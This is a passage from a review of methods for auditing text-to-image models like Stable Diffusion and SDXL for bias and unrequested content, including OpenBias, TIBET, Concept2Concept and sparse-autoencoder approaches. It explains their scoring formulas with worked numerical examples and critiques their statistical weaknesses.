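| Woman / man | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "She is a doctor" / "he is a doctor" | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
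| "A doctor who is a woman" / "a man" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| First names (Sarah / John) | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ms. / Mr. with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The plain wordings agree well in SD 1.5. Names and titles agree less, and Zeng and colleagues point out that a name can also suggest an age or a culture. The large difference between "a doctor who is a woman" and "a female doctor" in SDXL is harder to explain. The low correlations are also uncertain. If each is calculated from ten profession averages, the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from about −0.19 to 0.86.

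The same approach can rank many descriptions at once. Zeng and colleagues measured how close gender-neutral descriptions of faces were to "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". A bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to the portrait of a man, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to the portrait of a woman. They subtracted one distance from the other because a description can be far from both for an irrelevant reason, such as producing a colour picture when the two portraits come out in black and white. The differences again tracked the share of women in images generated from the descriptions.

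With more than two groups, the method subtracts the average distance to all the groups. Among the hairstyles, a curly afro was relatively closest to "African", and long, wavy hair that fades to blonde was furthest away. These results are unsurprising, which is reassuring for a test of the method, but they all come from targeted probing.

### Would the text encoder give the same groups?

In the clustering maps, every caption starts from the same noise and passes through the same network, so any difference between two vectors must originate in the text encoder's output. The U-Net can then enlarge that difference, shrink it or combine it with other information. The text encoder would probably place "chicken soup" near "chicken noodle soup" even without an image model attached.

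Zeng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run HDBSCAN on the text encoder's output for the same captions. If the groups were the same, using h-space would just take extra computation to sort captions by meaning. If square plates formed a group in h-space but not in the text encoder's output, that would be much better evidence that plate shape is important in the image network.

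An association would still be real if there were a match, since the text encoder's representation has a remarkable influence on the image (*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, 2025). But a match would change where developers should look for the cause. Zaleska and colleagues' work on self-attention suggests that the image network also fills in some details itself, so the cause may lie in different places for gender, plate shape and soup.

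### What distances on the map mean

A t-SNE map is easy to over-read. The method starts by converting distances into the probability that caption i would choose caption j as its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between captions i and j, and the sum runs over all captions other than i. The method sets σ_i so that each caption has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the dots on the page so that the neighbour probabilities between dots match those between captions as closely as possible.

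*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed how much information this discards. If every squared distance grows by the same amount C, the numerator and every term of the sum shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

For example, suppose that captions in the same group are all at distance 1, and captions in different groups are at distance 2. The groups are clearly separate. Now add 96 to every squared distance. The distance within a group becomes √97, or about 9.85, and the distance between groups becomes √100, or 10. The groups are now barely separate, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

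Bergam and colleagues proved that for any map with well-separated groups, there are datasets with arbitrarily weak separation that produce the same map. They built one that reproduces the map of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. They also found that very small changes in the distances can produce completely different maps, and that t-SNE often draws extreme outliers inside ordinary groups. Earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated groups in the data will appear on the map, but a reader who sees groups on a map can't infer how well separated they are in the data.

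These results matter more for the soup finding than for the plate groups. According to SCALEX's supplement, the clustering uses the full vectors, so the plate groups don't depend on t-SNE. The separation of Asian and Western soups is much weaker evidence because it was read from the t-SNE map. To test it, a researcher could calculate the average distance within and between the two sets of soups in h-space, then shuffle the labels many times to see how often chance gives an equally large gap. Even a clear gap might only reflect the words in the captions, such as "miso" and "cheddar".

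### From a group to a count

Zeng and colleagues counted images only for the targeted comparisons. They published no counts for the food or LAION groups, so their clustering hasn't yet confirmed any associations in the sense used here.

Confirming an association would be straightforward but tedious. For the plates, a researcher could select the captions in the square-plate group that don't mention a plate's shape, generate images from them with many new seeds, and use a VQA model to record the shape of each plate. The researcher could then compare the results with those for similar captions outside the group. If square plates were much more common with the captions from the group, the map would have revealed an association. If not, the vectors would have captured something that doesn't affect the image.

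In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this extra step with a different method on the same middle layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the activations at each position in the image as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because only a few features are active at each position, each is more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

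They used 50 COCO captions and the prompt "a photo of a" followed by each of ten professions. For every prompt they generated 5,000 images, which makes 300,000 in total, and trained a separate autoencoder. They were looking for things the model can draw but rarely does, so they scored each feature by

score = distinctiveness × (1 − share of images in which the feature is active)

Distinctiveness is the CLIP distance between the feature's typical images and the average image for that prompt. It is meant to filter out features that are rare because they are noise. GPT-5.2 then named the high-scoring features from the images that activated them most. Unlike SCALEX's naming step, this can describe things that no caption mentions.

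For the caption "A train going down a track at full speed", the method found two rare kinds of image in Stable Diffusion 1.4: trains seen from the front with large plumes of smoke, and trains seen from the side with strong motion blur. For "a photo of an assistant", SDXL occasionally drew cats and dogs, a bias few people would have thought to list in advance. For doctors, the rare features included female doctors and doctors in framed portraits.

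Two vision-language models then checked the images for each named attribute. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attribute appeared on average in 20.5% of the profession images and 22.0% of the COCO images. In a separate study, 25 people each looked at ten random images for each of five professions and counted how many showed each of six attributes. The average count was lowest for chief executives, at 0.7 of the ten images, and highest for sheriffs, at 2.6. The features therefore correspond to visible and fairly rare things.

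A rare attribute isn't necessarily underrepresented, however. Most photographs of doctors don't show a framed portrait, and it is unclear why a model should draw more of them. Sreelatha and colleagues define bias as any unevenness between attributes, which makes equal shares the reference, but they accept that someone who knows the application has to decide which findings matter. The method also finds only what a model can already draw. Because it needs 5,000 images and an autoencoder for each prompt, it is far too slow for the 500,000 captions that SCALEX mapped.

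### Models without a middle layer

SCALEX depends on the U-Net's narrow middle layer. Most newer models use transformers, which pass information through a long series of similar blocks without compressing it in the middle, so no single block is the obvious one to record. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the adaptation to future work. Their comparisons and clustering would work on any list of numbers, but someone would have to show that the numbers from a given block track what appears in the images, as Δ did for gender.

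One alternative is to look at attention instead. Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, use the cross-attention layers to draw two heatmaps over each image, one for a profession and one for gender or race. The second word needn't appear in the prompt. They keep the hottest parts of each map and calculate the overlap:

overlap = area in both maps / area in either map

They interpret high overlap as a sign that the model has entangled the two concepts. Across 20 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average overlap between profession and gender was 0.363. If each map kept a random 30% of the image, the share their threshold implies, the overlap would be about 0.18.

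One method balances the output by adding gender words to prompts. It reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.59 to 0.14, but the overlap rose slightly, to 0.393. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that bias can persist inside a model whose images look balanced.

A simpler reading is that the prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" somebody, so the words for a job and a gender would both be associated with the face. The paper's figures for individual occupations support this. Journalists had almost equal numbers of men and women, with a gap of 0.02, but a high overlap of 0.434. Mechanics had a gap of 0.88 and an overlap of only 0.175. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and gap is weak and negative, at about −0.3, whereas two measures of the same bias should correlate positively. Overlap may well measure something real about how the model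 builds an image, but it is poor evidence of a gender skew.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the overlap was lowest near the middle of the U-Net. For five occupations it was 0.15 to 0.19 there, roughly the chance level, compared with 0.42 to 0.48 at the start. The middle layer still appears to carry information about gender, since Δ comes from that layer and tracks the images fairly well.

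Chakraborty and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The heatmaps would need adapting for transformers that mix text and image in the same attention layers, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The method is also a form of targeted probing, because the researcher has to name both concepts in advance.

Sparse autoencoders are more promising for open exploration, because they can learn a dictionary from any block. Sreelatha and colleagues tested theirs on FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer, with the single prompt "a photo of a doctor". The autoencoder found female doctors with curly or afro-textured hair and doctors in masks, and the attributes it identified appeared in 11% of the images. But more of the high-scoring features than in the U-Net models were hard to interpret, and their heatmaps were often spread across the picture. The researchers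 suspect the block they chose, one of many, keeps less information about position.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*D-Scope*, 2026) compared such choices more systematically. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two transformer models, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and the treatment of the activations. An autoencoder could reproduce the activations accurately but use only a small part of its dictionary, and many of its features could have too few example images to show what they meant. An auditor who relied on accuracy, the usual measure of success in training, could therefore end up with a dictionary that misses a lot.

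Xu and colleagues then tested whether features that look meaningful can control an image. They described each feature by the 64 image patches, each from a different image, that activated it most, and searched the dictionary with phrases such as "red dress". Searching for the whole phrase sometimes returned a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" worked better on average, though it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture.

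Across 1,000 test cases, strengthening a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a comparison method that had access to activations from the desired image. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several strengths for each case and chose the best. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the dress any further but nearly doubled the unwanted changes elsewhere. A feature that activates on red dresses may therefore be a poor guide to what makes the model draw one, so an auditor who finds a suspicious feature in a transformer still has to generate images and count how often the suspected association appears.

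## Can a language model propose which biases to look for?

*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo et al., 2024) measures bias by counting generated images rather than examining the model's activations. A language model reads ordinary captions and suggests possible biases, the text-to-image model generates images from the same captions, and a VQA model checks the images for each suggested bias. Because this method needs only prompts and images, it should also work on transformers.

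### From a caption to a question

The language model, Meta's Llama 2, takes one caption at a time and lists possible biases, each with a set of classes and a question that would tell the classes apart. For "A picture of a doctor", one suggestion is "person gender", with the classes male and female and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" Another is age, with the classes young, middle-aged and old.

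Llama 2 works from written instructions and a few examples. According to the supplement to *OpenBias*, the researchers took these examples from the model's own earlier output to avoid adding human ideas about bias. This choice also reinforces any preconceptions Llama 2 already has.

The next step removes captions that already contain the answer to a question, such as "An image of a large dog" when the question is about the dog's size. Llama 2 checks each caption for the answer, and a program then removes any that mention one of the classes or a synonym from ConceptNet, a public database of how words relate.

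Llama 2 processes each caption without access to earlier ones, so it can describe the same bias in several ways. The program merges biases that share at least 75% of their classes and drops any with fewer than 30 captions. For COCO, this left more than 90 biases, including person gender, kite colour, wave size and ski slope difficulty. The list still has separate entries for "pizza topping" and "pizza toppings".

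D'Incà and colleagues used captions from Flickr30k and about 123,000 COCO captions selected for mentioning a single person. For each bias, they picked 100 captions at random and generated ten images from each, using different seeds. The VQA model LLaVA 1.5 then answered the question for all 1,000 images by choosing one of the classes or "unknown".

The researchers leave out the "unknown" answers when they calculate the score. This is reasonable when a few images are unclear, but it can hide how few images the score is based on. If the model answers "unknown" for six images of a doctor and "male" for the other four, the score is 100% male, based on four images.

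### Turning the answers into a score

OpenBias scores each bias by how unevenly the images fall into the classes:

severity = 1 − H / log(K), where H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of images in class c, K is the number of classes, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 when every image falls into the same class. If nine images show men and one shows a woman, H is 0.325 and log(2) is 0.693, so the score is 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53.

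The baseline is therefore an equal share for each category, whether the categories are horse breeds or genders. The score also does not depend on the direction of the bias, so nine women and one man would score 0.53, the same as nine men and one woman.

The list of classes affects the score even when the images stay the same. Suppose Llama 2 adds "non-binary" as a third class and LLaVA never chooses it. The entropy is still 0.325, but the score rises to 0.70 because log(3) is 1.099. OpenBias combines the classes that Llama 2 suggests for different captions, so an unusual suggestion for one caption can raise the scores for other captions.

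Ten images are also too few for a precise score. A model that draws two classes equally often would still average about 0.08, because ten images usually don't split exactly five and five, and about 2 in 100 captions would score 0.53 or more by chance. With ten classes, the average would be 0.23. A high score from ten images is therefore a reason to generate more.

### One caption at a time, or all together?

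D'Incà and colleagues calculate the score in two ways. The context-aware version uses the images from a single caption, while the context-free version first averages the class shares over all captions for that bias.

Suppose a model draws only dirt bikes for "a man riding a motorcycle through mud" and only cruisers for "a man riding a motorcycle down a highway". Each caption scores 1, because all its images show the same type. When the images are pooled, half show dirt bikes and half show cruisers, so the score is 0. Pooling an even mix of nurse and engineer captions hid two opposite skews in the same way.

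The results for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) were similar. Motorcycle type scored much higher within captions than in the pooled images, so the type the model generates seems to depend on the scene. Bed type scored high on both measures because the model generated mostly double beds whatever the caption.

The gap between the two scores is informative in itself. If every caption counts equally, then

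average caption score − pooled score = I / log(K)

where I is the mutual information between caption and class, a measure of how much knowing the caption helps to predict the class. A general default, such as the double bed, gives a high pooled score and a small gap. A large gap means that something in the captions changes what the model adds, which is what makes an association specific to a prompt. With only ten images per caption, chance would create a small gap too.

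*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the two versions can disagree. The team, which includes several of the OpenBias researchers, used the same score on 66,240 images from FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Each prompt described a person from one of 92 occupations and gave no particular setting, a setting related to the job, or an unrelated one. A vision-language model described 30 properties of each image, such as clothing, objects and camera angle.

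| Score | No setting | Unrelated setting |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations pooled | 0.452 | 0.499 |
| Average of separate occupations | 0.724 | 0.694 |

With unrelated settings, the images for each occupation became slightly more varied on average, although the pooled score alone makes these settings appear to strengthen the stereotypes. Kolli and colleagues explain that unrelated settings pull different occupations towards a shared default, so they look more alike.

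They also warn that the score measures concentration, not harm. Camera perspective had one of the highest pooled scores, at 0.972, meaning that nearly all the images used the same perspective. This may make the images monotonous, but it doesn't stereotype anyone.

### Yellow trains and a dirt road

OpenBias found familiar skews in gender, age and race, along with others that few auditors would have listed. The table shows some of the captions for which SDXL's images were skewed.

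| Caption | Bias | What SDXL tended to draw |
|---|---|---|
| "A train zips down the railway in the sun" | Train colour | Yellow trains |
| "A photo of a person on a laptop in a coffee shop" | Laptop brand | Laptops with an Apple logo |
| "A cop riding a horse through a city neighborhood" | Horse breed | Quarter horses |
| "The lady is sitting on the bench holding her handbag" | Person attire | Formal clothes |
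| "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road" | Child race | Black children |

D'Incà and colleagues also compared SDXL with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2. The three models had broadly similar rankings, with somewhat higher scores for SDXL. Models can have similar scores but opposite results. For the dirt road caption, the two older models consistently generated children with lighter skin, so the association between a dirt road and a Black child may be specific to SDXL.

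The researchers interpret the dirt road as a sign of poverty and the result as a harmful stereotype. That is plausible, but the images from this caption can't show that the road is responsible, because SDXL might draw Black children just as often for a small child hurrying toward a bus on a paved street. The published images are also selected examples, and the researchers describe their assessment of context as only qualitative.

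The same pipeline can score real photographs, which gives a second baseline besides equal shares. In the ranking for COCO's own photographs, train colour was near the bottom and bed type near the top. So people photograph trains in many colours, and SDXL's yellow trains depart from both COCO and equal shares. Its double beds seem closer to what people photograph. COCO is not SDXL's training data, though, so this comparison doesn't show where the model learned either tendency.

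### Changing the prompt to find the cause

The dirt road result needs a comparison between prompts that differ in one respect. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) makes such comparisons. A language model (GPT-3.5) reads a single prompt, suggests biases that might affect it, and writes counterfactual prompts that each change one thing. For "a philosopher", these might specify a woman or a Native American philosopher. The text-to-image model generates 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual.

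A VQA model then answers questions about all the images, and the program counts the words in its answers. It compares the original images with each counterfactual set using

similarity = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

where a and b are the frequencies of a word in the two sets. Suppose the only words are "man" and "woman", and the original 48 images show 40 men and 8 women. Compared with 48 images of men, the similarity is 40/56, or 0.71. Compared with 48 images of women, it is 8/88, or 0.09. The original prompt is much closer to its male version, and TIBET turns the spread between the similarities into a bias score from 0 to 1.

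For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest scores for culture, gender and facial expression. The VQA model classified most of the philosophers as Greek. When the prompt specified a Native American philosopher, only two of the five most common words, "man" and "serious", stayed in the top five.

Counterfactuals can also show how one property affects another. The ratio of men to women in images of pharmacists rose when the prompt placed them in Asia or Africa and fell when it placed them in Europe. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) develops this idea but uses predefined questions about social biases, which makes it closer to targeted probing.

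TIBET compares whole prompts, while *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) tries to find the individual word that drives a bias. After the VQA model answers a question about an image, GradBias calculates how much a tiny change in the numbers representing each word of the prompt would affect that answer, then ranks the words from largest effect to smallest. Unlike OpenBias, it requires access to the text-to-image model's internals.

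To test the ranking, the researchers took 391 captions, deleted one word at a time, and generated new images. They treated the word whose removal changed the class shares most as the correct answer. GradBias ranked it first for 44% to 49% of captions, depending on the model, compared with 36% to 38% for a random choice. The improvement is modest, but the correct answers are also noisy, because each comparison used ten images from before the deletion and ten from after, and two such sets can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance.

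The researchers also replaced some of the top-ranked words and looked at what changed in SDXL's images.

| Original word | Replacement | Change in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | Person | From men to women |
| Tennis (court) | Basketball | Children with darker skin |
| Passenger (train) | Cargo | From varied colours to mostly yellow |
| Person (on a laptop) | Teenager | More laptops resembling MacBooks |

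The train example refines the earlier finding because SDXL drew passenger trains in various colours. An audit that used only captions about passenger trains could therefore have missed the link with yellow. These are single examples without published counts, but anyone with access to the model could repeat the comparisons with more seeds.

### How open is the search?

D'Incà and colleagues describe OpenBias as "open-set" because nobody supplies a list of biases, though Llama 2 arguably does. Llama 2 receives the captions but not the images, so its proposals are guesses about what the text-to-image model might add. If a model put a clock in every kitchen, OpenBias would detect this only if Llama 2 had proposed a question about clocks.

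The rest of the pipeline narrows the search further. The 30-caption threshold removes a bias that Llama 2 suggests for only 20 captions, however strong the bias is. The question has to cover the right property, and the classes have to include what the text-to-image model generates. Even a sensible question may be too hard for the VQA model, which is one reason *MineTheGap* found skewed images for some COCO captions that OpenBias had not flagged.

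Chinchure and colleagues measured part of this problem. For each of 100 prompts, they showed people ten possible biases, some from the language model and the rest chosen at random, and asked which might affect the images. People agreed with 90% of the model's suggestions, but the model had suggested only 54% of the biases that people selected. That figure rose to 87% for common social biases such as gender, so the model was best at finding biases that researchers already test for. The true coverage could be lower than 54%, because people could not add biases missing from the ten options.

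I would still call OpenBias open exploration, because its list of biases depends on the captions and can surprise the people who run it. With Flickr30k, it proposed biases about artists and workers that did not appear for COCO. When the researchers ran it on machine-written captions of portrait photographs, its questions covered beards and nose piercings. But it explores only the questions a language model proposes from a caption, which cover less than everything a text-to-image model might add.

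OpenBias's results are easy to check. A cluster in h-space has to be interpreted before anyone knows what bias it represents, whereas OpenBias produces a named bias, a question, the captions, and a set of images. Someone who doubts that SDXL favors Apple laptops can count the logos in the ten images. Checking is worthwhile because D'Incà and colleagues found that people chose the same majority class as OpenBias in only 67% of cases. Reviewers can use the ranking to decide where to start, and developers can rerun the same captions and questions on a new model. The main burden is generating the images, since 90 biases at 1,000 images each would require 90,000 images per model.

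A language model's suggestions are much less reliable without proper testing. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model look for patterns in another's images, such as the kinds of scene in which it draws mostly orange cats. They tried five methods that let the language model decide when it had found a pattern, then retested each claim with 100 new prompts. On average, an estimated 51% to 67% of the claims about images were false, depending on the method. OpenBias should do better because it counts images before it reports a bias, but its ranking doesn't correct for the number of biases and captions it checks.

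Madras and colleagues propose a correction called DISCO. For each suspected pattern, the language model first specifies a statistical test and a baseline, such as orange cats in 20% of images. Each batch of new images gives a p-value, which the program converts into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across batches. With one possible conversion, e = 0.5/√p, a batch with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and two such batches give 5 × 5 = 25.

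The e-value threshold depends on how many patterns the search has tested. Under the basic rule, if the search has tested 20 patterns and the user allows 10% of findings to be false on average, it can report five findings only if each has an e-value of at least 20/(0.1 × 5) = 40. DISCO adjusts this rule so that the search needn't fix the number of patterns in advance.

In the image experiments, about 1% of DISCO's findings were false. DISCO also confirmed more patterns than the uncorrected methods did, averaging 6.9 per run compared with at most 3.7. However, the researchers had told the language model which topics to investigate, including orange cats and right-handed people, so it only had to work out where each pattern appeared. An auditor could take the highest-ranked biases from OpenBias, choose a baseline for each, and test them with DISCO on new captions.

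## What appears when everything in the images is counted?

OpenBias sets its questions before it generates any images, so it can only find what those questions cover. Concept2Concept, a method by Abdel Magid and colleagues, generates the images first, runs an object detector over them, and then looks for patterns in the detector's labels. If a model puts a clock in every kitchen and the detector labels the clocks, the clocks appear in the counts.

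### From images to counts

The auditor writes a set of prompts or samples them from a dataset, then generates several images from each. The detector labels the concepts in every image and draws a box around each one, so a person can check what the label refers to.

For most of their studies, Abdel Magid and colleagues used Florence-2, a vision-language model that writes a caption for the image and then locates the things the caption mentions. The count therefore includes only what the caption mentions, and might miss a small clock in the background. When they compared five detectors on about 3,000 images, Florence-2 produced the most distinct labels, though a longer list of labels isn't necessarily more accurate. DETR, which can detect only the objects on COCO's fixed list, was of little use. Two other detectors found different things in the images even when given the same phrases to look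 for.

The simplest summary is a concept's frequency, the share of all images that show it, which depends on the mix of prompts. The next is the coefficient of variation (CV), which measures how much the frequency changes from prompt to prompt:

CV = standard deviation of the concept's frequency across prompts / average frequency

Suppose shoes appear in 90% of the images for each of nine prompts. Their CV is 0. If a cane appears in 90% of the images for one prompt and in none for the other eight, its average frequency is 10%, the standard deviation is about 28 percentage points, and the CV is 2.8. Abdel Magid and colleagues call concepts like the shoes persistent and concepts like the cane triggered. A persistent concept is a general default of the model, at least for those prompts, while a triggered one may be something the model associates with a particular prompt, unless the prompt asked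 for it.

Chance alone can make a rare concept look as if certain prompts trigger it. With 100 images per prompt, a concept that appears in 1% of images regardless of the prompt would have a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 1, compared with 0.1 for a concept that appears in half of the images. The researchers therefore ignore concepts below a minimum frequency.

For pairs of concepts, they use three measures that computer scientists developed to find products that supermarket customers buy together:

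- support = share of images that show both A and B
- confidence = support / frequency of A
- lift = support / (frequency of A × frequency of B)

Confidence is the share of images with A that also show B. Lift is the number of images showing both divided by the number expected if A and B were unrelated, so a lift of 1 means no relationship. In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 images of streets, 100 of which show a bicycle.

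| Other concept | Images with it | Images with it and a bicycle | Support | Confidence (bicycle to other) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 800 | 84 | 8.4% | 84% | 1.05 |
| Basket | 50 | 30 | 3.0% | 30% | 6 |
| Accordion | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

People rank first by both support and confidence, but only because they are in most of the images anyway. Lift corrects for this. By that measure, baskets appear with bicycles six times as often as expected by chance. But the accordion has the highest lift because of a single image, so auditors usually set a minimum support before they sort by lift.

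### Joggers, wheelchairs and a band

In their first case study, Abdel Magid and colleagues combined three ages with three actions in prompts of the form "A photo of a [age] person [action]". They generated the images with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of SDXL that needs four denoising steps. About 60% of the jogging images showed a woman, while about 80% of the running images showed a man.

Few people would think to list "jogging or running" as a possible gender bias. The result is also easier to interpret because the two words mean nearly the same thing. Each can serve as a reference for the other, so readers can see that the model treats them differently without deciding what share of joggers should be women.

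Women and leggings appeared together in 205 images of jogging, 23 of running and 4 of sprinting. Jogging had about nine times as many of these images as running, but only about three times as many images of women, assuming that the running images without a man showed a woman. So the model seems to put a larger share of women in leggings when they jog than when they run.

These results may not apply to ordinary SDXL. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower models they replace, using prompts that didn't specify an object's colour. After a correction for chance, between 5% and 30% of the images would have had to change colour for the two distributions to match. The Lightning model was near the low end at 6%, which is reassuring, although gender could shift more than colour. The figure was about 7% for a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 similar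 to the one used for the h-space maps.

The second group of prompts described "a person with" a disability, bipolar disorder, a chronic illness, cerebral palsy, a limb difference or hearing loss. Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to see whether counting could reproduce what earlier focus groups had found, in which people had complained about stereotyped images of disability. They generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

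Nearly all the images for "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. This is a large bias, since any survey of disabled people would find a far lower share of wheelchair users. The prompt about cerebral palsy mostly produced young boys, and the one about chronic illness often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts. Sticks also appeared with the shorts, and in the boxes they looked like tree branches. The researchers suggest that the sticks may be poorly drawn crutches.

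The wheelchairs also show a weakness of lift. If every image for a prompt contains a wheelchair, the lift between a wheelchair and anything else in those images is exactly 1, the value for unrelated concepts. An auditor who looked only at pairs of objects for that prompt would miss its strongest association, the one with wheelchairs. The auditor could find it by counting how often wheelchairs appear, or by comparing the images with those from other prompts.

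Concept2Concept can also check images that someone else generated. StableImageNet is a synthetic copy of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. It contains 100 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of 1,000 classes. Abdel Magid and colleagues noticed that dreadlocks repeatedly appeared with beanies, masks and skis, and traced these images to their classes.

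For several classes, the model drew the wrong thing. A turnstile in ImageNet is a mechanical gate, but the model drew a band called Turnstile. "Redbone" is a breed of hound, but the model drew people. The researchers also flagged "drake" and a class of brass instruments whose label includes "trump", both of which are also names of famous people. In most of these cases, the model gave an ambiguous word the wrong meaning, and a longer prompt might have prevented the mistake.

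The classes "ski" and "ski mask" are more troubling. The images for "ski" showed people with particular skin tones and hairstyles instead of skis. A classifier trained on these images could learn to recognise skis by people's hair.

### The Pick-a-Pic audit

The case studies so far used prompts built from templates, whereas the Pick-a-Pic dataset contains prompts that people typed into an image generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues took ten random samples of 1,000 examples from its training set and kept the user's preferred image from each example.

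The preferred images matter because they influence other models. *Pick-a-Pic* used the preferences to train PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will like, and recommended it for evaluating new text-to-image models. Developers can also use it to choose the best of several images. If the preferred images contain something harmful, PickScore may give higher scores to models that produce more of it.

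The audit found pornography, sexualised depictions of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Some images also sexualised men and boys. The researchers traced the detected concepts back to the prompts and found that many of these prompts had not asked for anything sexual. Other prompts in the dataset did ask for abusive or violent material.

Pick-a-Pic had tried to remove such content by filtering its prompts with an unpublished list of keywords. No list of keywords can catch content that the model adds when the prompt doesn't mention it. Counting what was in the images revealed the ones that the filter had missed.

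A user's preference for an image doesn't show that the user wanted its content. The web app showed two images at a time and offered a new one only after the user picked between them. This repeated until the user changed the prompt. A user who disliked both images could still have recorded a preference for one.

The audit also covers a dataset of images from several models, so it can't show how often any particular model produces such images. The dataset usually has only one image per prompt. In that case, a concept's frequency for each prompt can only be 0% or 100%, so the CV depends only on the concept's overall frequency and adds no information.

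The random samples covered less than 2% of the dataset's more than half a million examples, so the rest probably contained more of the same material. Cleaning or withdrawing the dataset would not change a version of PickScore already trained on it.

Images like those in Pick-a-Pic had already been found in LAION-5B. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection also reported similar images in NudeNet, which researchers use to build detectors of sexual content (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*).

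### Three numbers for a whole model

Concept2Concept produces long lists of concepts. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Try Before You Bias, which scores a model with three numbers. A captioning model called BLIP describes each image, and a program compares the objects in that description with those in the prompt.

The first number, *Jaccard hallucination*, measures how much the two lists differ:

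hallucination = 1 − (objects in both lists / objects in either list)

If the prompt mentions an apple and the image shows an apple on a tree, the lists share one object out of two, and the score is 0.5. The score also rises if the model leaves out something mentioned in the prompt.

The second number, *distribution bias*, measures how evenly the counts are spread across the unrequested objects. Despite the name, a higher score means less bias. The program counts each object, rescales the counts so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0, sorts them, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. For five objects with counts of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the area is 2.0. For counts of 10, 3, 2, 2 and 2, it is about 0.6.

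The area used in this measure grows with the number of different objects, so a model can improve its score by adding more kinds of objects. The measure is also undefined when every object appears equally often, which ought to be the ideal result, because the rescaling then divides zero by zero.

The third number is the *miss rate*, the share of images in which a classifier doesn't recognise what the prompt asked for.

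To test the measures, Vice and colleagues planted biases in four models, so that a prompt for a burger, a coffee or a drink would produce the branding of McDonald's, Starbucks or Coca-Cola. Some of the test prompts were COCO captions that mention these products. The distribution measure ranked the models as expected, with the most heavily altered ones as the most biased. This check is useful because the right answer is known, but a planted logo is much easier to detect than most natural associations.

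The underlying counts can be more informative than the scores. Vice and colleagues used gender-neutral prompts such as "a person wearing a watch". BLIP's captions of images from the unaltered Kandinsky model mentioned a man 2,033 times and a woman 536 times. For DeepFloyd-IF, they mentioned a man 1,392 times and a woman 776 times. When Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated the profession prompts with their own method, they found a noticeably lower share of women than Vice and colleagues did.

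Because the method needs only prompts and images, it can cover many models. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. For each model, they generated three images of each of 100 random objects. They combined the three measures into one score:

combined score = −[ln(distribution) + ln(1 − hallucination) + ln(1 − miss rate)]

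Lower values mean less bias. General-purpose and photorealistic models both averaged about −1.6, while art and anime models averaged about −1.2. The general-purpose models improved somewhat over the period, and the art and anime models got worse. Vice and colleagues also compare Stable Diffusion versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5 and conclude that it improved with each major version, but their full results are less consistent.

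| Model | Released | Distribution (higher is better) | Hallucination (lower is better) | Combined (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | 11.7 | 0.56 | −1.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 11.8 | 0.53 | −1.69 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 8.7 | 0.51 | −1.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 11.6 | 0.49 | −1.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 14.0 | 0.50 | −1.94 |

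Hallucination fell over time, but the distribution score shows no clear trend, and SDXL has a worse combined score than the two older models. The two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out a week apart, yet they differ more from each other than 3.5 Large does from 1.4. With only 300 images per model, chance may account for some of these differences.

The combined score is also a debatable measure of bias. Its implicit baseline is an image that contains only the requested object, which few people would want from every picture. The average hallucination score was about 0.55, so prompts and images shared roughly 45% of their objects. (Vice and colleagues misread the score as a 55% overlap.) Many of the unshared objects could be ordinary context, such as a table under an apple. The model with the worst combined score, an anime model, failed to produce a recognisable version of the requested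 object in 79% of images, which is mainly a failure to follow the prompt.

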